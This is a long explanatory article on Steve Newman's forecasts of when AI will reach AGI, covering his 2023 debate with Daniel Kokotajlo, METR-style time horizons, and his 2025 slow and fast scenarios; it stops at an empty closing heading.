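# Steve Newman's AGI timeline forecasts, 2023–2025, and how they stand in 2026

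## Who Steve Newman is and what he was forecasting

Steve Newman is a Californian software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Writely, the online word processor that became Google Docs. Since 2023 he has written mostly about artificial intelligence, particularly how long it will take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do the full range of work people do. His forecasts have been cautious by the standards of the field. In late 2023 he thought it highly unlikely that AI could take over nearly all remote jobs within four years. In January 2025 he thought AGI was at least four years away even if progress went fast. He based both judgements on his sense of what real work demands, acquired over a long career in software.

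### Career and newsletter

Newman learned to program in 1975. According to the Roots of Progress Institute's profile *Steve Newman*, he has been the technical founder of eight software startups. In 1990 he and Sam Schillace wrote Spectre, a multiplayer tank game. They later founded Writely because they were fed up with emailing Word files back and forth, Newman recalled in *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*.

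At Google, Newman worked on infrastructure. He was technical lead on the company's first transactional database to span several regions, which had to keep records consistent across distant data centres, and he led the effort to unify file management across Google's office applications. In 2011 he started another company, Scalyr. The security firm SentinelOne bought it in 2021 and now runs its own data platform on the technology. Newman left in early 2023, shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-4, the model that drew him into AI.

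Newman named his newsletter, Am I Stronger Yet?, after a blog he kept from 2010 to 2012. The title refers to the saying that whatever does not kill you makes you stronger. Newman explained in *About This Blog* that producing bugs for close to half a century had given him many chances to get stronger. He considered changing the title in 2023 but did not do so until April 2025, when he launched a nonprofit, the Golden Gate Institute for AI, with Rachel Weinberg and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman. Weinberg had founded The Curve, a conference that brought together several hundred people from AI companies, think tanks, startups and safety organisations in November 2024.

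The newsletter became Second Thoughts. Newman explained that he wanted to reconcile what other people had written about the news rather than be the first to report it. The example that bothered him most was a disagreement about timelines. One well-qualified group had just published AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in as little as three years. Two researchers from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had given an interview whose title put AGI 30 years away. Although Newman followed the subject daily, he could not work out how the two views related.

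Newman has never worked in an AI laboratory. On LessWrong, where he comments as snewman, he described himself as having 35 years of experience in software engineering and none in AI. His forecasts depend on what an engineering job involves, which he knows well, and on how quickly a laboratory can train a model to do it, which he knows less about.

### Language models, reasoning models and agents

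The systems in question are mostly large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In his 2023 essay *Process vs. Product*, Newman described how developers train one. They start with a network whose connections have random strengths and feed it an input such as "The capital of France is". The output is also random, such as "toaster". An automatic procedure then adjusts the connections to make "Paris" a little more likely and every other word a little less likely, and repeats this trillions of times with different text. In his account, developers settled on next-word prediction largely because trillions of examples were already available, since any human writing supplies both the input and the correct next word.

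A model works on a limited stretch of text at a time, called its context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window must hold the instructions, any documents the user supplies and the model's own earlier output. The model keeps what it learned in training, but it loses anything new that leaves the window unless other software stores it and feeds it back in. This is a handicap on long jobs. An engineer who has spent six months on a program knows why a colleague rejected a design in the second week, but a language model has that information only if somebody wrote it down and the note is in the window when it is needed.

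Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are language models given further training to work through problems at length before answering. The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. DeepMind had used the same principle for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good results from bad, which is easy for a game of Go or a sum with a known answer. Newman had asked in 2023 how anyone would judge a million machine-written novels. Long reasoning also costs money each time a model does it, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over every later use.

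An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It is usually a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses again. Newman saw few practical uses for the early agents of 2023, such as Auto-GPT. He has since become a heavy user of coding agents. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall*, he described the personal tools he had built with them, including a dashboard for tracking the agents.

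### Whole projects instead of exam questions

Newman did not take results such as GPT-4 passing the bar exam as a sign that human-level AI was close, though many people did. This was partly because of his own history with exams. In high school he twice won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. He had been programming for almost ten years by then, but he wrote on LessWrong that he would not have been much use to an engineering team, because he had no idea how to plan a project, organise a large codebase or read between the lines of a badly written requirements document. Almost two and a half years after the first medal, he struggled in a college class to debug a fairly simple piece of code.

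Newman's own memories are weak evidence about machines, but he also made a general argument. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), he called exams proxies, meaning tests that people adopt because the thing they care about is hard to measure. A bar exam stands in for practising law, and chess once stood in for reasoning. A good proxy is tidy, in that the booklet contains everything the candidate needs and the marker can score every answer. Newman argued that this tidiness lets a machine succeed by methods that are useless outside the test, such as searching through chess moves or drawing on an enormous memory of training text.

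So he proposed a sliding scale based on whether an AI could, on its own, complete a software project that takes a skilled programmer an hour, eight hours or a month. The project had to require planning and revision, which excluded jobs that are long only because they are repetitive, like correcting every spelling mistake in a large program. He also saw why nobody had built such a test for long tasks. Measuring how long a one-month project takes a person means paying someone for a month to get a single data point, and once the tasks are public, solutions can leak into the training data of later models.

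When a discussion on LessWrong turned to possible bets, Newman defined the scale more precisely. He suggested finding the task length at which an AI could complete 80% of real assignments, with length measured by the time a reasonably skilled engineer who already knew the code would need. An unreliable system could pass a much lower threshold by luck, while a much higher one might demand more than human engineers manage.

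That is very close to the measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025 under the name of time horizon. METR's researchers time human experts on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half. In simplified form the curve is

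$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer.

An imaginary model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. If *β* is 1, for simplicity, it succeeds 1/1.25 of the time, or 80%, on half-hour tasks, where *t/h* is a quarter. On eight-hour tasks, where *t/h* is 4, it succeeds 1/5 of the time, or 20%. By the 80% standard that Newman suggested for a bet, the model's horizon is half an hour.

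The two hours refer to how long a task takes a human; the model itself may take five minutes or all night. The tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which much office work lacks, so the figure does not mean that the model could take over any two-hour slice of somebody's job. The model also fails about half of the two-hour tasks, and a contractor with that record would soon lose the contract. Newman's forecasts depend heavily on this reliability gap between a system that often succeeds in a demonstration and one that people can trust to finish real work unsupervised.

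### The two milestones

Newman's dates refer to two different events. He didn't choose the remote-work milestone himself; he took it from a 2023 debate on LessWrong in which Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, was the main advocate of short timelines. It is the point at which AI can do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Newman tested it against a sample task, a software project that takes a competent engineer a week. Such projects might make up less than 1% of remote work, he allowed, but jobs that demand at least that much ability surely make up more than 1%. An AI that could not manage the project would therefore miss the milestone. (Managing it would not be enough to reach the milestone, of course.)

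His own definition of AGI, which he used in January 2025, is broader. To qualify, AI must be able to take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a competitive cost. He counted physical work and jobs that do not exist yet as part of that activity. Other definitions also use economic effects, such as the $100 billion in profits and 10% world economic growth that METR mentions, but Newman's is based on replacing people.

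Reaching the remote-work milestone would not amount to AGI in Newman's sense. His 2023 milestones also included a robot that could walk into a house it had never seen and do the laundry. If AI could do the work of every remote programmer, translator and bookkeeper but no such robot existed, the remote-work milestone would have been reached, but cleaners, cooks, nurses and electricians would still have their jobs.

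In theory, AI could also meet Newman's definition of AGI without being able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Suppose those jobs account for 10% of economic activity, and AI can replace people everywhere except in a fifth of them. It would then cover 98% of the economy, enough for AGI on Newman's definition, but only 80% of remote jobs. Nobody expects this to happen, since physical work looks harder to automate, but it shows that a date for one milestone can't simply be read as a date for the other.

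The list of remote jobs is also fixed as of 2023, while the economy will change as AI takes over some tasks and people's jobs shift towards whatever it still does badly. Newman had noticed this problem in 2023 with his work-based milestones. Because he counted future jobs in his definition of AGI, its requirements increase as AI improves.

### Medians, earliest plausible dates and scenarios

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Their earliest plausible date is the one before which they think the event is very unlikely. The two can be far apart. For example, someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040 has a median of 2040 but might call 2029 the earliest plausible date. A scenario is a story, with dates, about how events might unfold, and it need not include any probabilities.

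Newman has mostly published earliest plausible dates and scenarios. In 2023, for example, he called the remote-work milestone "highly unlikely" within four years, or before about November 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, so he thought the milestone about as likely as not by then. Newman was much less definite about later dates. He would not argue with confidence that the problems he saw, such as losing track in long chains of thought, would still be unsolved in 2030.

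He came closest to a central estimate in *The AI Progress Paradox*, also from 2023, where he wrote that his unit of time for AGI appeared to be "decades", not "years". He was then partway through a series of essays that he planned to end with a proper timeline, and he said he did not yet know what it would be. He gave no median or probability for AGI in *The AI Progress Paradox*, *Process vs. Product*, *Toward Better AI Milestones* or his 2023 LessWrong comments. No such figure has been found from 2024 either, though a less-read post from that year could contain one.

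He also avoided giving numbers on related questions. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models the economics of AI, had estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson's median was 2.9 years, with an 80% chance that it would take between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Newman expected it to take somewhat longer and gave several reasons, but no figure of his own.

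In January 2025, *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025) described a slow scenario and a fast one. Even in the fast one, AGI was at least four years away, or about the end of 2028, which is again an earliest plausible date. Newman reposted the essay on LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, where a reader questioned one of the dates in the slow scenario. Newman conceded that he was "handwaving", and the date may or may not have been near his median. (Another commenter, not Newman, estimated a 20% chance that AI would speed up research labour tenfold by January 2027.) He hoped readers would take from the essay its list of abilities that AI would have to acquire on the way to AGI, and he was happy for somebody else to improve the dates.

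## 2023 and 2024: why Newman doubted AGI by 2027

In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, speculated that human-level AI might be two or three years away. *Time* magazine had published a chart showing AI catching up with people at one skill after another, from recognising handwriting to writing code. Newman accepted that the progress was real and fast. In *The AI Progress Paradox* he tried to explain why he still expected human-level AI to take decades.

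### Why the finish line recedes

Newman argued that nobody can see the full extent of some problems until they have solved part of them. His main example was the self-driving car. Promising results in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles run by the US defence research agency DARPA, set off a multi-billion-dollar race to build them. Sixteen years later, Waymo and Cruise cars had driven millions of miles without a driver but were still not ready for general use. Engineers could not discover the problem of windblown rubbish until their cars could stay in lane, and the cars could not drive enough miles to meet fire engines until they could cope with rubbish. One Cruise car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. As far as Newman knew, nobody had foreseen that people would put traffic cones on the bonnets to confuse the cars.

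The paradox in the title is that as engineers make progress, they discover more of the job and raise their estimate of its size. Newman expected the same with AGI, so he thought anyone extrapolating from current models' abilities would probably predict too early a date.

He also thought the skills on the *Time* chart were more alike than they looked. A new employee could start on any of them in their first five minutes, knowing nothing about the company, and a qualified person could finish each item in a few minutes without going back to revise. Newman pointed out that when a tennis player wins all four major tournaments, nobody asks whether the player will win the Tour de France next. He expected larger models of the same kind to keep succeeding at the same kind of task, but he knew of no argument that more neurons and more training data would give them a long-term memory.

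These arguments are reasons to expect AGI later, but they fit a delay of three years as well as one of thirty. The comparison with self-driving cars is also harsh, because a car has to get things right the first time to avoid killing people, whereas a program that writes code can run it, detect failures and try again. But Newman also warned that particular tasks often turn out not to need general intelligence, as happened with chess and the AP Biology exam, so people should be ready for AI to master some of them unexpectedly quickly. If software engineering were one of those tasks, an AI could pass his one-week programming test while still far from AGI.

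### How small errors add up

Some simple arithmetic (not Newman's) shows why the reliability gap matters so much for long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the mistakes are independent of one another. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, will finish the whole job with probabilities

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.999^{100}\approx 0.90.$$

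The two systems would look the same in a short demonstration, since both nearly always get the next step right, but an employer who gave them whole projects would soon notice the difference. The better system's success rate also drops to 37% on a job of 1,000 steps, so each tenfold increase in length requires roughly a tenfold cut in errors to keep the same success rate.

The least realistic assumption is that nobody repairs the mistakes. People make many mistakes in a week of programming and fix most of them before anyone else sees them. If the 99% system caught and repaired nine out of ten of its own errors, it would do as well as the 99.9% system. But Newman thought language models had never learned to check and revise their work.

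### Finished work and the work behind it

He had set out the reason in *Process vs. Product*. Developers train language models on finished text, which leaves out nearly everything the writer did to produce it. The training text includes the Sherlock Holmes stories but not how Conan Doyle devised the plots, and working programs but not the debugging. Newman asked GPT-4 ten times to multiply 3,523 by 5,573, and it never got the right answer (19,633,679). Schools teach children a procedure for long multiplication rather than expecting them to pick it up by reading a lot of correct answers.

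Longer work also has procedures, but they are messier. Someone writing a textbook may realise mid-chapter that the next idea depends on one planned for later, and stop to revise the outline. Newman doubted that a program could handle such work by having a model divide it into steps and then calling the model once for each step, because nobody can list all the steps in advance.

Newman considered two sources of better training data. One was recordings of people at work. Google Research had trained a programming tool on the sequence of edits its programmers made. Given a blank file, the tool wrote a working skeleton first and then added features, much as a person would. But the recordings held only the edits, so the tool learned nothing from the time programmers spent thinking. The other source was practice by trial and error, as in AlphaGo's training. The drawback was that the model often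 gets a single verdict at the end of a whole attempt, while a language model in ordinary training gets a correction on every word. Newman suspected that developers might have to solve the problem again for each occupation.

Newman did say how he might be wrong. AlphaGo had studied tens of millions of games before it reached champion level, whereas a person who played ten a day for 20 years would get through 73,000. He thought it would change everything if researchers found a way for machines to learn from as few examples as people do, but that AGI would take more than one such breakthrough. He was also fairly sceptical that models would learn to talk themselves through complex reasoning within a few generations, perhaps helped by suitable examples in training. OpenAI's o1 did something close to this in 2024. Newman had added that such a model would still need training on each kind of task,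 and o1 did need special training, so he was wrong mainly about how soon the ability would arrive.

### The exchange with Kokotajlo

In late 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of Epoch published a long conversation on LessWrong called *AI Timelines*. Their median estimates for how long it would take AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs were four years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Newman, commenting as snewman, argued that Kokotajlo's four years was "highly unlikely".

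Newman's test case was a software project that would take a competent engineer a week. He said language models lacked the long-term memory to manage several days' work. They also had no mechanism for working iteratively or exploring, because they had been trained to produce the final text in one pass. Newman thought an AI might in principle write a week's worth of software in a single pass, but only with vastly superhuman ability.

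Developers already had workarounds, such as programs that searched a store of documents and pasted the relevant passages into the model's context window, or prompts that told the model to write out its reasoning step by step. Newman compared these to old-fashioned AI, in which programmers wrote rigid rules by hand, and expected the workarounds to fail in the same way on messy real problems. Kokotajlo replied that they might be good enough after a few years of tinkering. He agreed that there would be no AGI without progress on memory and exploratory work, but he thought that progress had already begun. He said that if little more had come of it in four years, he would admit to having been "totally wrong about something".

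Newman and Kokotajlo largely agreed about what models lacked but disagreed about how fast laboratories could supply it. Kokotajlo pointed out that models lost track during long reasoning because nobody had trained them to reason at length. He added that the raw models behind ChatGPT had not been good assistants either until OpenAI trained them to be, and that a hundred million people a day were now using ChatGPT. He asked Newman what he would try if he were running a laboratory determined to win the race to AGI.

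Newman answered that in a nearby universe he would be raising money for a company to do that. He expected the effort to succeed eventually, but he doubted it would by 2027 because there was too little suitable data. Language models had improved quickly because there was an enormous amount of text to train them on, but there was no comparable supply of day-long or week-long trains of thought, or of records of people debugging difficult programs. Researchers would have to find new techniques, refine them, scale them up and turn them into products, which was a lot to do in four years. He also suspected that debugging complex code requires so many kinds of thinking that only a general intelligence could do it well.

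Kokotajlo had the stronger argument here, at least on method. A shortage of recorded examples seriously hinders training by imitation but is less of a problem for training by practice, because a lab can generate new attempts at a programming task whenever it likes and run tests on the results. Newman knew this from AlphaGo, but he doubted that anyone could find enough varied tasks and judge the answers properly. Tests don't show whether code is easy to read or does what the customer had in mind.

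They also disagreed about how much GPT-4's coding ability meant. Newman thought coding was a minor part of engineering, and compared inferring engineering ability from it to predicting that a robot that chisels well will soon be a great sculptor. Kokotajlo said that he worked in research at OpenAI and could see how much of the job was coding. He expected models to manage many of the remaining parts within a few years, but would not go into detail to avoid seeming to leak secrets. Newman stopped arguing the point because Kokotajlo had inside information that he lacked. That was a reasonable concession, although Kokotajlo also said that he had held these views since before he joined OpenAI.

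Newman conceded one point to Kokotajlo, who blamed the small economic effect of AI so far on "schlep", the tedious work of turning a capable model into a usable product. Newman asked why, in that case, no lab had shown a model completing even one substantial engineering project under favorable conditions. Kokotajlo clarified that existing models could not do 99% of remote jobs even after a century of schlep, but that they could be producing at least ten times as much value as they were. He compared them to the internet of 2000, which could technically have supported many later businesses that nobody had yet built. Newman agreed, and thought he had probably misread the original conversation.

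### Hofstadter's law

Kokotajlo had said that he could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025 but that things tend to take longer than he expects, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. He had also sketched a scenario for discussion. It began in early 2024 with a model that could read a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard, and reached superintelligence by the third quarter of 2026. (He explained later that this was a thought experiment and about a year faster than his median.)

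Newman thought Hofstadter's law applied to this kind of reasoning. The law, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined in 1979, is that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. A plan lists the steps the planner can foresee, but most delays come from steps the planner didn't foresee. Newman makes the same point about self-driving cars.

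Kokotajlo accepted that the law applied in full to some of his reasoning. When he imagined AGI arriving very soon, he was imagining a plan in which most of the ingredients already existed and only had to be assembled. For dates five or more years away, he extrapolated trends instead. On those trends, AI would beat people on every current benchmark by about 2030, which he thought might well amount to AGI. A trend line already includes past delays, so it needs no further allowance. He had made an allowance for delays in the plans, and without it his median would have been earlier than 2027. He said the allowance might be too small, but that the proper correction was to double or triple a plan's timeline, not to add ten years.

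Newman agreed that the law is not a valid objection to a trend line. He wrote that his only complaint was that Kokotajlo had not allowed enough for the law in the scenarios where AGI arrived quickly.

Newman and Kokotajlo disagreed less on this point than it sounds. From late 2023, 2025 was about two years away, and doubling that wait gives 2027 while tripling it gives roughly the end of 2029. Kokotajlo himself considered a correction of that size normal, so Newman could have been right about 2027 within it. It also fits with Newman's refusal to argue confidently that the problems would still be there in 2030. The two were far apart on later dates. Newman said that his intuitions about the period beyond five years were more like Erdil's, but that he had "nothing coherent to add" on the subject, and in the exchange he gave an argument only for his doubt about the next four years.

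### Looking for something to bet on

Kokotajlo asked Newman whether there was some ability that Kokotajlo expected to see within three years and Newman did not. For coding assistants, Newman suggested measuring the task length at which an AI could complete 80% of real assignments, and how long people could usefully leave it to work before checking on it. He preferred the 80% measure because it was less ambiguous. A slow AI can take all night to do a small job, so the hours it runs unattended are a poor measure of how much it gets done. He would have liked to test memory and exploratory work directly, but could not think how.

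He had just been struggling with the same difficulty in *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* (2023), the LessWrong version of his essay on milestones. A test of the form "an AI does this for the first time" is easy to pass by a fluke. In 1984 a publisher brought out a book by a simple program called Racter, and people were interested in it only because a computer had written it. Newman therefore wanted tests that depended on particular missing abilities, and he listed four that he thought AGI would need:

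- long-term memory, built into the model and its training instead of added by other software;
- iterative exploration, including editing and debugging;
- creativity and insight, by which he meant finding a succinct explanation for a complicated set of facts;
- robust reasoning, which he thought might be the common remedy for invented facts, plain errors of logic and the tricks that users play to make a model break its rules.

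He proposed testing AI on ordinary jobs. An executive assistant has to remember an employer's preferences and must not hand over the employer's email to a stranger who sends cleverly worded instructions. A mathematician has to produce theorems that a competitive journal would publish. He also proposed measuring what share of the open requests for improvements to public software projects an AI could handle without help. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, had 1,654 such requests at the time. But he wrote in *Toward Better AI Milestones* that once AI could handle a certain kind of request, people would use it to clear all the requests of that kind. Only requests that AI couldn't handle would remain open, so the score would stay near zero however good AI became.

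There is no sign that Newman and Kokotajlo ever made a bet. Newman said he would think about terms. Kokotajlo then asked him for his probability for each stage of the scenario, and guessed that Newman would change his mind most if laboratories found a way to train models as continuously running agents. Newman does not seem to have answered. A few probabilities from him in late 2023 would have made his forecast much easier to score.

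Kokotajlo got further with Erdil. He reported in a comment on *AI Timelines* that over dinner they had found an event he expected within four years and Erdil did not expect within 15. The event was that Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, would be able to carry out most of his ideas for machine-learning experiments with AI assistants in place of engineers. They agreed that whoever was wrong after four years would move towards the other's view.

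### The same four obstacles in 2024

In April 2024, amid rumours that OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, Newman wrote that the thing to watch was whether it brought meaningful progress towards AI that could act as an agent. He predicted that capable agents would require "fundamental advances" in memory, exploration, robust reasoning and creative insight, the four abilities on his 2023 list. He quoted the post in Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025).

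He was sticking to his diagnosis, then, and it was specific enough for someone to check. Unfortunately, he and his readers could easily disagree about what counted as fundamental. The largest context window on the original GPT-4 held 32,000 tokens, or about 25,000 words. By April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo offered 128,000, and Google had announced a Gemini model with a million. A window that size can hold the notes for quite a long project, which looks like the sort of workaround that Kokotajlo thought might be enough. It is still not memory in Newman's sense, because the model itself learns nothing that lasts. (Newman went back over all four abilities in August 2025.)

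By November 2024, when Newman published "AI is Racing Forward – on a Very Long Road", o1 was out and models were getting better at long reasoning. He now wrote that the real obstacles might be hard to anticipate, and that people would only begin to identify them when they saw future models perform "astonishing feats" yet fail to write a tightly plotted novel. This repeated the self-driving car argument and may well be true, but it is much harder to test than the list of four abilities, because a model that acquired all four and still fell short would only confirm it. The novel is the only specific test it offers, and Newman had admitted in 2023 that he did not know how to define a good one.

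A later comment under *AI Timelines* gave Newman's doubts some support from a better-informed forecaster. The commenter had taken part in the original conversation, was replying to Kokotajlo, and looked back on 2024 as a year without AI personal assistants, so she was almost certainly Cotra, writing around the beginning of 2025. She had expected that by then a ready-made agent would be able to book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough to be worth using. None had appeared, she still found AI agents useless, and her intuitions were "somewhat closer to what Steve Newman describes in this comment thread". She may have meant a different thread, from January 2025, in which Newman discussed what it would take for AI to speed up research tenfold. She also wrote in the comment that people seemed to be getting 5% to 30% more done with AI, and that going from there to ten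 times as much within a couple of years felt somewhat aggressive.

She still did not share Newman's view. Her timelines had shortened substantially since 2023, mainly because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take a person a few hours. The missing assistants did not change her dates much, and on that point she was largely deferring to people around her who thought their absence did not matter much.

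## January to April 2025: a slow scenario, a fast scenario and the dispute over AI 2027

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. It reportedly scored far higher than earlier models on programming contests and on FrontierMath, a set of problems that even specialist mathematicians find very hard. After an autumn of discussion about whether AI progress had stalled, people were soon debating whether AGI was a few years away.

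Newman's *Are We on the Brink of AGI?*, published on 6 January 2025, describes the slowest path to AGI he could make a good argument for and the fastest he could describe "with a straight face". He offered neither as his central forecast. He wanted to compare them to find differences that would show up early. He thought there was a case both for and against AGI arriving soon. AI was close to elite skill at programming, and its progress was speeding up. But as far as he could tell, o1 and o3 were mostly no better than older models at problems without black-and-white answers. He also saw no obvious progress on long-term memory, and language models had yet to do anything of major importance in the world.

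### The slow scenario

In the slow scenario, larger models and more data no longer bring big improvements. Reasoning models keep setting records, but only on encapsulated tasks, which come with all their inputs and an answer that somebody can mark right or wrong. Problems that take a person more than a few hours are especially difficult. Laboratories don't know how to train the judgement a model needs to choose among so many possible steps, or how to give it detailed access to knowledge out in the world.

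In this scenario, the technology industry calls 2025 the Year of the Agent, but most agents work poorly. They struggle to find the information they need or to decide when to change the plan, and they still fall for scams. Better agents would require breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and those come only every few years. Newman compared the Year of the Agent to the "Year of the LAN", the breakthrough year for office networks that pundits announced through most of the 1980s and early 1990s. He imagined pundits still announcing the Year of the Agent well past 2030.

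People still find many uses for AI by carving encapsulated pieces out of their work. The gain is smaller than they hope because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a share *p* of a job *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

In Newman's example, AI can help with half of a job. If it does that half ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long, a speedup of about 1.8 times. If it does that half 1,000 times faster, the overall speedup is still just under 2 times, because the other half takes as long as before.

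The same limit applies inside the AI laboratories. AI makes their researchers about twice as fast, but people still have to come up with the new concepts. When the scenario ends in 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some large companies and job markets, but the world overall has not changed drastically. Newman left out wars, other catastrophes and a deliberate pause, any of which could slow progress further. He gave no date for AGI in this scenario.

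### The fast scenario

In the fast scenario, synthetic data (training material that machines generate) removes the shortage of good text, because a laboratory with enough computing power can make whatever data it needs. AI tools also speed up the engineers who build the training systems, and the gains compound. Progress comes from many experiments running in parallel, so companies can spread their data centres to wherever there is electricity.

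Newman expected an awkward middle period in which AI would be superhuman at self-contained maths and coding problems but unable to set a research agenda. Human researchers would still be the bottleneck for ideas, but they could run so many experiments that they would stumble on discoveries. One discovery would probably let AI keep and revise its own notes and to-do lists. Another would be continuous learning, which would let a model get better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches, or make headway on a hard problem after being stuck for a few days. Continuous learning would also help AI do AI research. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT gave October 2023 as its training cutoff, so its models had no deep knowledge of newer research techniques.

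In the scenario, these advances mean that 2026 really is the Year of the Agent. The scenario also assumes that researchers find a way to apply language models to messy problems that can't be separated from their context. Newman had "no clear idea" how they might do that quickly, but he included it because the scenario depends on it.

### Where the end of 2028 came from

Newman based his date on the time between GPT-4 and o3. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and o3 was rumoured for January 2025, about 22 months later. He counted one major breakthrough between them, reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning that models had generated themselves. He thought AGI would take several more, and so at least twice as long. Forty-four months from January 2025 is September 2028, which Newman rounded to the end of the year. He made no separate adjustment for larger budgets and help from AI, which might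 shorten the wait, or for easy data, spare chips and talent running out, which might lengthen it.

This rough calculation takes its rate of progress from a single interval. At one breakthrough every 22 months, two would take until September 2028 and three until the middle of 2030, so "several" fits Newman's date only if breakthroughs start to come faster. He made the same point elsewhere in the essay, writing that AGI within three or four years would require at least one a year. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, one reader listed seven advances of similar size from the previous ten years, including the transformer and having models write out their reasoning.

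Another reader doubted that anyone could count the missing breakthroughs in advance. A language researcher in 2015 might have expected to need separate breakthroughs for grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world, but all three came from making models bigger. Reinforcement learning might produce planning, note-taking and persistence in the same way. Newman declined to defend his count. This is the strongest objection to his date, because he had no argument that the abilities he considered missing were separate problems.

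He did allow for AGI before the end of 2028, but only if more or less all of three things happened:

- several major, unexpected advances arrived within about two years, each at least as important as the one behind o1, and dealt with specific gaps such as continuous learning and long-range planning;
- small improvements in training crossed some threshold and produced large improvements in planning, resistance to trickery and other key areas;
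- algorithms became more efficient so quickly that companies could run advanced AI on a massive scale despite the limits on chip production.

Readers disagreed about how extreme the two scenarios were. One called AGI in four years the "miracle" scenario and thought 20 years was more realistic. Another said Newman's fast scenario was close to their own median, and that their own fast scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2026. Kokotajlo liked the pair but thought the fast one was more likely.

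### What to watch in 2025 and 2026

The most important thing to know was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but Newman suspected that only people inside the laboratories would be able to see it. He therefore listed signs of a fast path that the public could observe:

- o3 impresses its users as much as its scores suggest, at least one more major step in reasoning models follows in 2025, and the training methods also work for problems without clear answers;
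- AI can do work that doesn't fit into a chat session, such as drafting a marketing campaign after searching a company's files for its past campaigns and their results;
- systems make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to fool;
- people widely adopt agents that operate in open settings such as the internet and can keep to a sensible plan for periods that grow to several hours;
- users give AI longer and longer tasks and find the results worth the wait and the cost;
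- AI spreads beyond enthusiasts because it can adapt to a job as a new employee would;
- a larger model, preferably before the end of 2025, is better at many things at once, as GPT-4 was;
- spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically;
- at least one fundamentally new technique a year matches reasoning models in importance.

Newman expected a fast path to bring major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. He thought slow, unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was not near. He added that AI's speed and breadth of knowledge might make up for one or two weak spots, and that regulation or inertia could delay adoption in the wider economy without slowing AI labs.

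Most of the signs take judgement to assess, because Newman didn't quantify "widely" or "major". But anyone could start checking them within months, an improvement on his 2023 forecast about the next four years.

### Were the unmeasured skills improving?

The slow scenario depends on the claim that reasoning models had improved only at tasks with clear answers, but Newman's evidence for this was thin. Julius Simonelli, who read a draft, asked how Newman could know this when other tasks are by definition hard to measure. Newman replied in a footnote that he was relying on other people's impressions, OpenAI's statement that o1 was mainly an advance in maths, science and coding, and some benchmarks he only vaguely remembered. He also gave a counterexample from the policy writer Dean Ball, who had been impressed by o1-pro's answer to a question about Beethoven's music and the development of the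 piano.

In the LessWrong comments, Thane Ruthenis went further than Newman. He guessed that AI companies had been improving whatever benchmarks measure while making roughly no progress on anything else. Kokotajlo answered that steady progress could look like that from outside. In his example, GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at innovation and reliability, GPT-3 was three below, GPT-4 two and o1 one. Users would have seen no innovations at any stage, even though the next model might match an average person. The numbers are invented, so the example doesn't show that AI was improving this way, but it does show that a lack of visible results is weak evidence against it. Newman, commenting as snewman, said his impression was closer to Ruthenis's.

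By February Newman sounded less sure. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025) argues that machines overtake people by doing a task differently, and most easily when human brains are badly suited to it. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Chess suits people better, and in 1997 IBM needed 480 custom chips to beat Garry Kasparov narrowly. Stockfish, a free program, could now easily beat Magnus Carlsen on a laptop, partly because a neural network adds something like judgement to its brute-force search.

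Newman suspected that exams were going the same way as chess, with models making up for weaker judgement through speed and memory. On ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of visual puzzles, o3 reportedly scored 92% on the public problems at a cost of about $2,900 each. Newman could usually get the key idea in five or ten seconds. (He warned against reading too much into this, since costs would fall and nobody had designed the models for that kind of input.)

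Newman wrote that he was "not sure which track we're on": models might have gained some judgement since GPT-3.5, or developers might still be exploiting a single leap that came with the transformer. If judgement was improving, even running a company might soon turn out, like chess, to be something computers can do well. If it wasn't, such work might have to wait for a breakthrough many years away.

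### Could AI make research ten times faster?

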